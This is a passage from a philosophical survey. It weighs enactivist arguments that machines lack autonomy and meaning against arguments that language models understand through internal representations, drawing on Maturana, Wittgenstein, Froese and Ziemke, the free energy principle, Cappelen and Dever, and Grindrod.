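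The step to dialogue requires each side to have autonomy that the other could threaten, and more features of this kind would not supply it. If a user overrules an assistant all day, the assistant does not become less able to continue, and it has no reason to leave. A developer could program it to end the conversation after ten insults, but this would not protect anything the insults had endangered. Enactivists trace the difference to precariousness. Birhane and McGann judge that the three missing characteristics are probably incompatible in principle with current architectures, which leaves open whether a machine with a different architecture could have them.

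Gahrn-Andersen (2026) argues in *Human languaging and large language models* that a man-made machine cannot take part in languaging in Maturana's sense, which takes place only between living systems, because these produce themselves. But Gahrn-Andersen also denies that language models are ordinary tools. A hammer does much the same thing wherever someone uses it, whereas a model responds to its users, can be used in almost any situation, and affects how its users think. The paper therefore uses a broader term for people's dealings with models, "enlanguaged cognition", which does not require both sides to be alive. This seems a sensible way to describe what happens to the user, though it means that the model's exclusion from languaging depends on how Maturana defined the word.

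*Linguistic Bodies* offers more than a definition, but precariousness plays almost no part in the middle steps of its account. Reusing a wave, correcting a gesture and making a signal portable require memory, flexibility and partners. Precariousness matters at the start, where the encounter has to frustrate somebody, and at the step to dialogue, where somebody has autonomy to lose. An agent whose task a user keeps interrupting might also seem to be frustrated. Someone who denies this has to rely on the earlier argument that only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own. The theory of language therefore gives no independent reason to deny that machines have purposes, and on this point it can be no more secure than the theory of life it depends on.

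The 2021 paper makes the exclusion look less secure. Cuffari and colleagues reply to a critic that agency emerges together with action rather than before it. An act that nobody intended can occur between people, and contributing to such acts can make them into social agents. This raises the question of why an AI agent could not become a social agent in the same way, by being drawn into enough shared work. They would probably answer that the people in their examples are already living bodies, and that interaction gives them an additional kind of agency. This answer is consistent, but it again relies on precariousness to exclude the machine.

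### Whether playing a language game is enough

Enactivists often appeal to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared speaking to playing games with public rules. In his best-known example, a builder calls "slab" and an assistant brings one. The word gets its meaning from its use in their work, and a private feeling of understanding would add nothing. This can seem to imply that whoever makes the right moves is playing the game and is therefore subject to its norms, whatever they are made of.

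Reto Gubelmann has defended a view of this kind. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues against him, he holds that training on human feedback draws models into some norm-governed practices, which gives their words meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. The comparison with children also supports this view to some extent, since adults correct a child's words long before the child can say what was wrong with them, and talk to babies as if the babies could answer.

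*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) goes further by removing human language from training. Its artificial agents start without words and develop a protocol because they earn a reward for succeeding at a task. The paper argues that this protocol meets the criteria for a language game because the agents use it regularly, it has public standards of correctness, and it belongs to a coordinated activity. Durt and colleagues' explanation does not apply here, because the agents had no human patterns to recombine. The protocol also resembles the early steps described in *Linguistic Bodies*, in which signals stabilize because they help participants coordinate.

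The usual reply relies on Wittgenstein's own distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* accepts that models behave appropriately but says that people *use* them within normative practices and that the models don't take part. It says that taking part requires experience, intentionality and accountability. Experience and intentionality don't help much in this dispute, since Gubelmann's opponents can't simply assume that models lack intentionality. Accountability is more useful because one can check who is answerable for what. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger can hold the airline to the promise, but it is hard to see what holding the chatbot to it would involve.

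Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops this point from the philosophy of language rather than enactivism. The paper describes conversation with a language model as a new type of language game in which humans do all the normative work. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences, and an output that no human takes up has no standing. Fenoglio says that this asymmetry does not depend on how capable the model is, and that a better model only makes it easier to forget.

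The claim about who answers for consequences is the most convincing. The other two fit a chatbot better than they fit agents that reject people's edits or exchange messages that nobody reads. Fenoglio discusses conventions that researchers have seen emerge among interacting models, and says these are stable patterns that still depend on human oversight at some stage to count as norms. The agents with the invented protocol are in a similar position, because their designers decided what counted as success by choosing the reward. But the builder's employer also decides what counts as a finished wall, and this doesn't stop the builder's assistant from following rules. Unlike the artificial agents, the assistant can dispute an instruction and takes the blame for a wrong slab.

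Under Fenoglio's criterion, a participant must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it, and it must bear the consequences. No performance test could show that a model meets this criterion, but people could change a model's position, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. An agent could, for example, hold its own money and pay compensation from it when it broke a promise. An enactivist would ask whether losing the money would be bad for the agent or would only reduce a number in its account. People hold companies to their word, although a company has no metabolism and feels nothing when it pays a fine. But a company consists of people who stand to lose from the fine, while the agent might be the only owner of its account.

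## The case that machines can meet the enactivist criteria

Enactivists who deny that language models have purposes rely on the claim that the models are not autonomous in the enactivist sense. This claim is about existing systems, so it leaves open whether somebody could build an autonomous machine. Some philosophers argue that the usual definition of autonomy already fits very simple computers. Researchers sympathetic to enactivism have also drawn up principles for building an autonomous machine and tried out parts of them in simulation.

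### A Turing machine and its tape

Thompson contrasts cells, ant colonies and people, which determine their own behaviour, with a cash machine, which follows instructions from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, think computers can also determine their own behaviour. On their mechanistic account of computation, a computer transforms states according to rules, and the states don't have to represent anything. This removes one traditional enactivist objection, that computation requires representation, but leaves open whether a computer can be autonomous. Their test case is a physical Turing machine, a device with a head that moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time and follows fixed rules about what to write, where to move and which internal state to enter.

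They begin with closure, which they explain with two thermostats. In the first, the sensor is in one house and the radiator it controls is in another. When the first house gets cold, the second warms up, but nothing in the second house affects the sensor. This system has an entry for inputs and an exit for outputs. In the second, both parts are in the same house, so the air connects the radiator back to the sensor, just as the wire connects the sensor to the radiator. The owner, who wants a warm room, will still call the temperature the input. But an observer could just as correctly describe the loop from the position of the wire, with the sensor producing outputs and the radiator receiving inputs. Maturana called such a loop functionally closed.

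Villalobos and Dewhurst treat a Turing machine's tape as part of its environment, although it usually counts as the machine's memory. They follow A. J. Wells, who went back to Turing's original comparison with a person calculating on paper. The head and its controls correspond to the person with a pencil and eraser, and the tape corresponds to the paper. What the machine writes affects what it later reads, so a feedback loop runs through the tape. A machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would lack this loop, like the thermostat split between two houses.

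The machine's structure also determines what counts as a stimulus. A symbol too faint for the sensor has no effect, while a readable one triggers a change without determining which change. One machine may replace a 0 with a 1 and move up the tape, while another leaves the 0 alone and moves down. Even a program written on the tape works as instructions only for a machine built to respond to it in the right way. Enactivists similarly say that an animal's senses and nervous system determine which stimuli it is sensitive to.

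Precariousness is harder to find, because people normally power a computer whether its calculations are right or wrong. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes how to find more of it, so that its computations and its fuel supply depend on each other. They conclude that this machine would have some degree of precariousness, or something close to it. Dewhurst makes a stronger claim in an online summary, where he says that a machine that also maintained its own physical structure would be precarious in just the same sense as a living system.

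In the original paper, Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only that the requirement of autonomy doesn't exclude computers. They don't claim to show that such a machine would have norms or purposes, or that it would be an individual in the enactivist sense, and they don't argue that cognition is computation. They accept that enactivists, who also connect cognition with subjective experience, may therefore have other, perhaps insurmountable, reasons for rejecting computational theories.

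### Whether autonomy becomes too cheap

An enactivist could reply that a definition which fits a thermostat is too broad to be useful. This objection is especially plausible for self-determination. Maturana held that *every* physical system responds according to its own structure, using push-button machines such as tape recorders as examples. A touch that would activate a phone has no effect on a marble table, so the table also "selects" its stimuli. If self-determination means only this, it doesn't set organisms apart from other physical systems.

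The reply also works against the two loops, at least by Di Paolo and Thompson's stricter test, which counts only processes that would stop without each other. A thermostat's sensor keeps responding to the air if someone removes the radiator, and a Turing machine can keep reading whether or not it writes. But Villalobos and Dewhurst draw their looser standard from enactivism itself, quoting Thompson's statement that the basic logic of the nervous system is a cycle in which movement and sensing depend on each other. Their argument shows that enactivists can't use this cycle to separate animals from machines.

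The fuel-seeking machine is a better candidate because its loop does consist of enabling relations. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a somewhat similar real robot, EcoBot-II, which was powered by fuel cells in which microbes digested unrefined biomass. They note that a normal robot with an empty battery sits idle until someone recharges it. In their view, EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious because its microbes can die, but its need for biomass still comes from outside. The same seems true of the imagined Turing machine. Without fuel it stops, but its parts remain intact and a passer-by could refuel it, whereas nobody can restart a bacterium that has starved to death.

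Froese and Ziemke nevertheless concede that if a robot really lived on the fuel it gathered, its foraging and its energy production would each depend on the other. In that case, they say, the autonomous system would be the pattern of activity that the robot and its surroundings sustain, not the robot itself. This pattern would end when the fuel ran out, even if the hardware survived. Enactivists who call networks of habits autonomous can't easily object that a pattern anyone could restart was never really at risk, because a person who gives up cycling also survives and may take it up again. The fuel-seeking machine is therefore a reasonable candidate for a minimal autonomy of behaviour, but it doesn't show that a machine's body could be autonomous in the way that a cell is.

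Some also doubt, more generally, that enactivism and computationalism can be combined. Mendes Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, defends the combination, again by separating computation from representation. On this view, whether a system computes depends partly on the describer's perspective, though the system's causal structure limits which descriptions are allowed. This removes some of the conflict, but it reconciles enactivism only with a weakened computationalism, which would not satisfy someone who thinks that computation alone explains the mind.

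Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025), in *Strange (mental) machines*, are less optimistic. They count Villalobos and Dewhurst's paper as part of a return to computational ideas, and doubt that computational accounts can replace what enactivists had hoped to get from the continuity of life and mind. They also pose a dilemma for enactivists about adaptivity, the ability to register whether things are getting better or worse and respond accordingly. Suppose an organism evaluates its situation through changes in its structure. If those changes occur because of what they mean to the organism, it must evaluate them too, and so on without end. If they happen by blind mechanism, it is unclear why evaluation should indicate a mind.

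The regress resembles Ryle's, and enactivists can stop it in a similar way, by denying that every evaluation needs another behind it. A bacterium can respond to a falling concentration of sugar without assessing its own response. But this answer accepts the other half of the dilemma, that suitably organized blind mechanisms can be enough for evaluation. If they are enough for a bacterium, enactivists have no general reason to deny that they could be enough for a machine.

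### Froese and Ziemke's design principles

Froese and Ziemke asked what engineers would have to build for things to matter to a machine. They had in mind robots in the tradition of Brooks. They accepted that a meaningful perspective on the world requires a loop of sensing and movement, but argued that the loop isn't sufficient. A heat-seeking torpedo has such a loop, but its target matters only to the people who launched it.

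Adding motivations by hand doesn't help. Domenico Parisi gave a robot two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. These affected its behaviour, but in Froese and Ziemke's view the robot wanted a drink only in a metaphorical sense, because an observer had attached the labels. They also discuss a hypothetical robot that counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter added a rule that it must stay on the left half, the robot would stop counting as cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing would make no difference to the robot.

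They therefore propose two design principles:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
- It must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, that is, a limit it has to stay within to continue.

They consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient for intentional agency. The second is much easier to meet if the experimenter chooses the limit than if the limit has to follow from the system's own identity, as a bacterium's need for sugar follows from its metabolism.

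Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI". A robot remains the same robot whether it is on or off, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going. Engineers can't solve the problem by specifying the robot in more detail, because its identity would still come from them. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can't solve it either. It tests many variants of a controller, keeps the best and varies them again, so it needs individuals to select from and a measure of success. Engineers would instead have to design conditions in which an agent forms by itself. Such an agent might also recover better from faults. A device that stabilizes its temperature can't do so once its temperature control breaks, but a system that maintains its whole organization would also repair the part that does the repairing.

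The argument explains well why labels and scores don't create norms, but its requirement that the designer have no direct influence on the agent is too strong. Parents and teachers deliberately shape a child's habits, and the habits can still become the child's own. The test is presumably whether the system now sustains its identity, even if somebody helped to produce it. An engineer might therefore start with an ordinary robot and let it develop activities that come to depend on each other.

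### Three partial successes in simulation

No experiment that Froese and Ziemke reviewed fully satisfied both principles. Some implemented one part of what the principles require, and each of these shows a different difficulty.

Di Paolo's simulated robots could recover from a severe disturbance. People who wear goggles that distort their vision eventually adapt, although evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for this. To model such adaptation, Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small wheeled robots that approached a series of lights. The algorithm also selected for controllers whose artificial neurons fired neither too much nor too little. When a neuron left this range, a built-in rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots turned away from the light, which drove their neurons out of range,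 and their connections kept changing until the firing stabilized. Some of the robots then approached the lights again. They also adapted to other disruptions they had never met during evolution.

Swapping the sensors is much like wiring a thermostat backwards. Unlike a thermostat, these robots responded by changing how they acted, so they had a form of sensitivity to failure. But the experimenter chose the range within which the neurons had to fire, and the link between stable firing and finding the light is largely arbitrary. A controller could regain stable firing while the robot went on avoiding the light, and nothing would be wrong by the controller's own standard. Froese and Ziemke say that better designs can reduce this problem but never remove it in robots of this kind.

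In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo returned to these models and asked whether habits might have an identity of their own, beyond that of the organism. Egbert and Barandiaran explored this idea with a simulated robot in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). They compare the robot's controller to a lawn on which people wear a path. The more people use the path, the less grass grows there and the more inviting the path becomes.

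As the robot moves, the controller stores "nodes", each of which records a combination of sensor and motor states and how that combination was changing. When the robot is later in a similar state, nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before and also pull them towards familiar states. Each node has a weight *w*, which determines the strength of its influence and changes over time:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

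Here *d* is 1 when the robot is in exactly the state that the node recorded, and falls quickly towards 0 as the robot's state becomes less similar. A node therefore fades unless the robot returns to the recorded state often enough.

In one experiment, a separate program drove a two-wheeled robot for 100 units of time, making it approach a light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it. The habit controller then took over, and every 50 units the experimenters moved the robot to a random place. Each robot continued to behave roughly as in training, including the wiggle. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without reinforcement, so it was maintaining the conditions for its own repetition. Egbert and Barandiaran also started untrained robots with 5,000 nodes from random walks, and report that these robots formed structured habits that exploited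 regularities in their interaction with their surroundings.

This comes closer to a norm that belongs to the system. The experimenters chose the first habit, but it then persisted because the robot kept performing it. The habit's only standard is whether it continues, so approaching the light and avoiding it are equally good, and neither benefits the robot. The programmers also wrote the rule that makes nodes fade, so an enactivist could object, as with a simulated metabolism, that the fading represents precariousness without producing it. The objection is weaker here than for a simulated cell. A simulated membrane doesn't hold any molecules together, whereas a physical robot with this controller would repeat some movements because it had repeated them before.

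A richer norm would probably require several habits that depend on each other. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat error as a failure of coordination among an agent's goals and its patterns of sensing and acting. Their example is an infant who has often found a toy in one place and looks there again after watching someone hide it in another. The habit of reaching works as before, but it no longer fits the infant's goal of getting the toy. A robot with one habit can't make this kind of mistake. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) extends the work on habit-based controllers to goal-oriented behaviour.

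Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki started from self-production instead. They simulated a cell on a grid. Its membrane was made of linked particles that decayed, and the cell repaired it from inside. They then allowed links to join the membrane, leave it and shift position. In uniform surroundings, the cell drifted at random. When one side had more raw material, the cell moved toward it, because its membrane broke and re-formed more often on the opposite side. The cell had no built-in sensor, motor or rule for finding material.

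In this simulation, the process that maintains the cell also directly moves it towards what it needs, a connection missing from Di Paolo's robots. But the cell doesn't detect whether it is doing well and adjust its movement. Froese and Ziemke suggest that a next step might be to let the cell control how often links leave its membrane, since that rate affects its shape and how fast it follows the gradient. They also report that enactivists disagree about whether a model of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous, and they treat such simulations as aids to thinking.

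### The free energy proposal

These experiments use quite different mechanisms, so a general mathematical description of their shared goal would help. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, look for one in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. They concentrate on sensorimotor autonomy, the self-maintenance of habits, because machines that produce their own bodies have proved so difficult to build.

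The principle starts from the observation that a system which preserves its organization keeps returning to a limited range of states. A fish is usually in water, and a person's temperature stays within a few degrees. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a sensory state *s* for a system of that kind, the "surprise" of the state is −ln *p*(*s*). A fish on land is in a very surprising state, whatever it feels. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can in principle reduce another quantity, the free energy *F*, which depends only on its sensory and internal states and is never lower than the surprise:

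F ≥ −ln p(s)

It can do so by changing its internal states to fit what it senses, or by acting to change what it senses. Friston calls the second method active inference.

This description risks making agency as easy to attribute as it was in the thermostat example. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually come to swing in step, and one can describe each as reducing free energy by "inferring" the other's movement. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *mere* active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system chooses between sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects from them. It favours sequences that are likely to bring about states it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty about its surroundings.

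Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It could "run" straight ahead or "tumble" into a new direction. It ran when it predicted that running would bring preferred conditions, and otherwise it tumbled and learned what tumbling did. With this strategy, it climbed a chemical gradient at least some of the time. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that the simulated bacterium tracked how well it was doing through changes in free energy, as adaptivity requires.

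Kiverstein and colleagues also sketch a model of closure. Each process in a network has a boundary of states through which it affects and is affected by the others. One process enables another if it keeps the other's inputs within the range the other needs to continue. If every process receives such support, the network maintains itself. This is a plausible translation of the enactivist definition, but they offer it informally and leave the actual models to future research.

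Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer object that the principle leaves out history. On their view, an organism does more than return to its usual states after a disturbance. Metamorphosis and learning a new skill change which states it can be in and which it tends towards, and what it becomes depends on its history. A system that settles back into a fixed range of states soon loses any trace of how it got there.

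Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity depends on history but deny that this rules out their proposal. A system that balances exploration against getting what it prefers must sometimes increase its free energy for a while. They argue that such a system would need *metastable* dynamics, in which it moves between patterns without settling permanently into any of them. It would also learn, and so carry traces of its past.

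This shows that such a system can have a memory, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A robot might move through a fixed set of patterns and learn which works best without acquiring a new kind of goal. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that most existing models specify in advance which actions the agent can choose from. To meet the objection, they would need a model in which the agent's own activity changed its options and preferences, as taking up the violin gives a person new ways to succeed and fail.

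Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raise a related difficulty. They studied simple systems to which the mathematics of the principle applies, and found that the system and its environment had to influence each other symmetrically. But an agent is supposed to change the terms of the interaction, as a diver does by pushing off from a rock. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that models are idealizations, and that a real system can temporarily violate a model's assumptions while conforming to them on average. This is a fair defence of a model that predicts long-term behaviour, but it is less satisfying here because they want the model to describe what makes something an agent. If the system departs from the model just when it acts as an agent, the model fails to describe its agency.

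Even a perfect model might describe autonomy without having it. Froese, who co-wrote the proposal, had earlier argued with Shigeru Taguchi that a simulated agent can't have meaning of its own. In a deterministic simulation, the program's constraints determine what the agent does, so meaning can't affect its behavior. They conclude that an agent's engagement with its environment must include some indeterminacy. But randomness wouldn't give meaning any influence either, since a coin toss is no more responsive to what matters than a fixed rule is. The argument may also rule out meaning in living things. If chemistry determines what a bacterium does, meaning can no more affect its behavior than that of a robot looking for fuel.

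## The case for understanding through internal representations

Attempts to build an autonomous machine usually assume that a system can't understand anything unless something is at stake for it. The main rival view is that a system understands a domain to the extent that it has inner states which track the domain's structure and guide what the system does. Suppose a language model gives directions around a town. If it has only memorized common routes, it will fail when a bridge on one of them is closed. If its inner states are related to each other as the streets are, it can work out a detour, and altering those states would make it give directions for a correspondingly different town. On this view, the model understands the layout only in the second case. It makes no difference whether the system is made of neurons or silicon, or whether getting lost would be bad for it.

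*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this view in three tiers: understanding of concepts, facts and principles. In the first tier, a model has an internal state that responds to the same thing under different descriptions. For example, "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain on Earth" might activate the same state. The paper adds that such mechanisms coexist with cruder rules of thumb. A model might therefore answer one question by understanding it and the next by a shortcut, and its users may not be able to tell which it used.

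### The reply to "just a predictor"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that the common objection that language models are just next-word predictors commits the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A critic could add the premise that prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't. This reply is a little hasty, because the critic could describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain sentences. But the critic would then have to explain how the network arrives at the right sentences, and saying that it predicts them doesn't explain that.

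In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the current debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) find two mistakes in the objection. It leaves out later training, which optimizes models for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a description of what the system does. They compare this to natural selection, which favours traits that lead to more offspring. It would be odd to conclude from this that eyes don't see. Similarly, keeping track of the pieces would help a network predict the next move in the record of a chess game.

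Another version of the objection is that models only repeat what they have memorized. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner answer that models memorize some passages word for word but also produce text absent from their training data, and that their capacity for memorizing is limited.

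In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that people who call models "just" something simple should specify which critical capacity the models lack. The demand is fair, but enactivists have already met it. Barandiaran and Almendros, for instance, say that language models lack individuality and norms of their own. Rebutting the claim that a model is "just a predictor" therefore removes a bad argument against machine understanding but doesn't answer the enactivist one.

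### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever argue for a much stronger conclusion, and they don't start from inner states. They start from what they regard as a plain observation: when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then rely on connections between mental capacities:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
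- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and therefore believes them.
- Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. Someone might accept that a model answers correctly but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that examinations would be pointless if correct answers were no evidence of knowledge, and that without knowledge the model's continued success would look like an unexplained fluke.

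Cappelen and Dever deny that this is functionalism, the theory that having a mind *consists* in having states that play the right causal roles. They treat behaviour only as evidence of a mind, so it doesn't trouble them that a mindless machine could conceivably behave in the same way. A person found standing over a corpse with a knife could be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't weaken the evidence. They accept that a critic could still defeat their argument by identifying a feature that minds require and showing that models lack it.

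They also argue that a model's mistakes don't settle whether it understands. Children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds. An alien with perfect recall would be wrong to treat humans' inability to remember what they did 742 days ago as proof that they don't think.

The argument therefore depends on the first observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people are excellent at detecting minds, and they estimate the success rate at well above 99%. People almost never discover that a neighbour had no mind or that a refrigerator had one. The early chatbot ELIZA fooled some users, but only briefly. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this contrast between ELIZA and current systems. The first is that accuracy can decline in long conversations,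 though this objection has less force against current agents. The second is that even consistent performance doesn't show that users are right to see a mind behind it, because better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

The second objection is more serious because, until recently, everything that could hold a varied conversation was also alive. People's record of success therefore doesn't establish whether they were detecting minds as such or living creatures of a kind that have minds. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry and reply that people readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures whose bodies are nothing like ours. But readers usually learn from the story that the creature has thoughts, so reading it doesn't test whether they can detect a mind.

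### Grounding and embodiment

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers. It learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen the things they talk about and couldn't pick them out if shown them.

Cappelen and Dever call this an absurdly high standard. A person can talk about China's Tianzi mountains without having been there, and can refer to the logician Kurt Gödel while being wrong about everything he did. According to externalism in the philosophy of language, they can do this because their words have the right causal and social connections to the mountains or to Gödel. A model's training text consists of words with these connections, so training connects the model to what the words refer to.

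Cappelen and Dever also reverse the order of the argument. We accept that people can talk about Paris without first settling on a theory of reference, and they think the same should hold for ChatGPT. In their view, it evidently tells its users things about Paris, so a correct theory of reference has to allow for this. The argument depends on that observation, which enactivists can reject. They can agree that users learn about Paris from the model's output, but describe this as learning from other people's words by means of a machine.

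On embodiment, Cappelen and Dever mainly answer the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in response to evidence from the world. They point out that many people revise their beliefs badly but still have beliefs. They report a conversation in which ChatGPT was told that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT put its confidence that a marble drawn at random was red at 99.9%, then lowered it to 0% when told that the marble was small. They say that being told something is a way of getting evidence, and that text connects a model to the world much as sense organs connect a person to it.

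A critic might object that a model, unlike a person, can't go and look when it doubts a report. Cappelen and Dever answer that it can check testimony against further testimony. The objection is weaker still for an AI agent that can run a program to find out whether it works. But these replies concern the body as a source of evidence, while autonomy-based enactivists care about it mainly because it makes things good or bad for an organism. Cappelen and Dever address that point separately, arguing that a model has goals, such as answering questions helpfully, and that its "life" goes better or worse as it achieves or fails to achieve them. Their argument derives well-being from goals, but enactivists think an organism's goals themselves come from what keeps it alive.

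They also question whether having only derived intentionality would disqualify a machine. Someone who thinks that quarks come in three colours can probably think this only because other people gave the word "quark" its meaning. Even the content of what she sees comes partly from evolution, which shaped her visual system. If intentionality were merely derived whenever it had an outside source, much human thought would be derived too. The argument has less force against Barandiaran and Almendros, who ask whether a system now sustains norms of its own, whatever their origin.

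### Meaning that comes with the words

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the more modest claim that a model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no intentional mental states. Most philosophers who discuss models apply theories of how thoughts get their content, but Grindrod applies theories of how words get theirs. One of these is Millikan's teleosemantics, which covers language as well as perception in animals such as frogs.

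On Millikan's account, a word survives because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. People keep saying "rain" because hearers respond to it in ways that suit both, and producing those responses is what Millikan calls the word's *stabilizing function*. The function of a declarative sentence is to give hearers true beliefs, and it keeps that function even when nobody believes it. Many things have functions without being about anything, and a function involves intentionality only if it works through a mapping onto the world. A bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is, and "It is raining" gives hearers a useful belief because it corresponds to a state of the weather. The account doesn't depend on what the speaker has in mind on a particular occasion.

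A machine's sentence is then meaningful if it belongs to the same history of reproduction. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not used the sentence, because the function of the words does not help explain the shape of the trail. Grindrod argues that a word's function does help explain why a language model produces it. Training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word, and its function is one of them. A bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, analyses usage too shallowly to pick up these factors.

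The contrast with the ant is convincing, but the contrast with the bigram model is less so. Even a bigram model produces "rain" after "heavy" because people had reasons to talk about heavy rain. The difference seems to be one of degree, so Grindrod needs to say how much sensitivity is enough.

Grindrod reaches a similar result from the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguishes the *producers* of a naming practice, who can recognize the thing named and add information about it, from its *consumers*, who rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this account, language models are consumers of all the names they use, so they use names meaningfully but depend on people who deal with the world more directly. New names are hard to explain on any view that says models merely inherit meaning. Millière and Buckner report that models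 can introduce names for things they have just made, such as parts of a picture composed of typed characters, and these names have no history to draw on. Grindrod adds that further work is needed on words like "that", whose reference often depends on a gesture or on what is in view.

If the history of words is enough to make a sentence meaningful, a meaningful sentence is not evidence that whatever produced it has a mind. A recorded announcement that the train is late can be false, but nobody infers that the loudspeaker has a belief about the train. Grindrod's argument is therefore too modest to support Cappelen and Dever's claim that models understand questions. Radical enactivists could accept most of Grindrod's argument, since they already hold that public symbols have content.

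Grindrod doubts that the first stage of training gives a model intentional states of its own, because predicting words is a task about words. A model could predict words equally well in an elaborate invented language that referred to nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training can produce such states. When people rate answers for truth, for example, training selects inner states that help the model get the facts right. On this view, a model can come to represent the world without a body, and a body would not be enough unless training also selected for representing the world.

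Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could make the difference, given that models were already impressive without it. This objection was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Millière and Buckner note that the most advanced models are further trained to write out their reasoning, and that these models consistently do better on reasoning tasks. In any case, how much a stage of training improves performance doesn't show what functions it creates.

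### What makes an inner state a representation

Millière and Buckner treat whether a model's sentences have meaning, whether it has inner representations and whether it has beliefs as separate questions, and agreement gets harder with each. They describe Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein as cautious representationalists, who find strong evidence of inner representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann say elsewhere that a belief-like state must track the truth, cohere with other such states, be readable in the same way across different topics, and guide what the model says. At the other end of the range, Cappelen and Dever attribute beliefs from behaviour alone.

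Engineers often call any activity inside a network a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) lists this as the least restrictive of several concepts of representation, on which any state that carries information about something represents it, even if the state affects nothing. By that standard, people's heart rates represent their excitement. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that together ask for more:

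- **Information:** The pattern of activity carries information about a property of the input.
- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose a network that checks grammar rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if something in the network represents a word's part of speech and can represent it incorrectly.

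Each criterion suggests a test, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with subject-verb agreement. To test for information, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for use, they remove this information, leave the rest of the activity alone, and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. To test for misrepresentation, they examine a sentence in which the network produced the wrong verb form. If the probe's prediction is also wrong, and correcting the activity corrects the verb, then the network probably got the verb wrong because it misrepresented the subject's number.

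Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has almost the same information condition as Harding but leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. That seems right, since a network could represent the subject correctly and still process that information badly later. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to see what would distinguish a representation from any other useful cause.

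Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its thoughts. They argue that finding a suitable inner state isn't necessary. A speaker might produce sentences by rough shortcuts that a community has corrected until they fit the grammar, and would still be following its rules even though no part of the brain applied them. They also argue that finding such a state isn't sufficient. Researchers sometimes construct the image that most strongly activates part of a network and find that it looks like a dog's snout, but the researchers supply that label. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever someone thought of Aristotle, its shape would not make the thought about Argentina.

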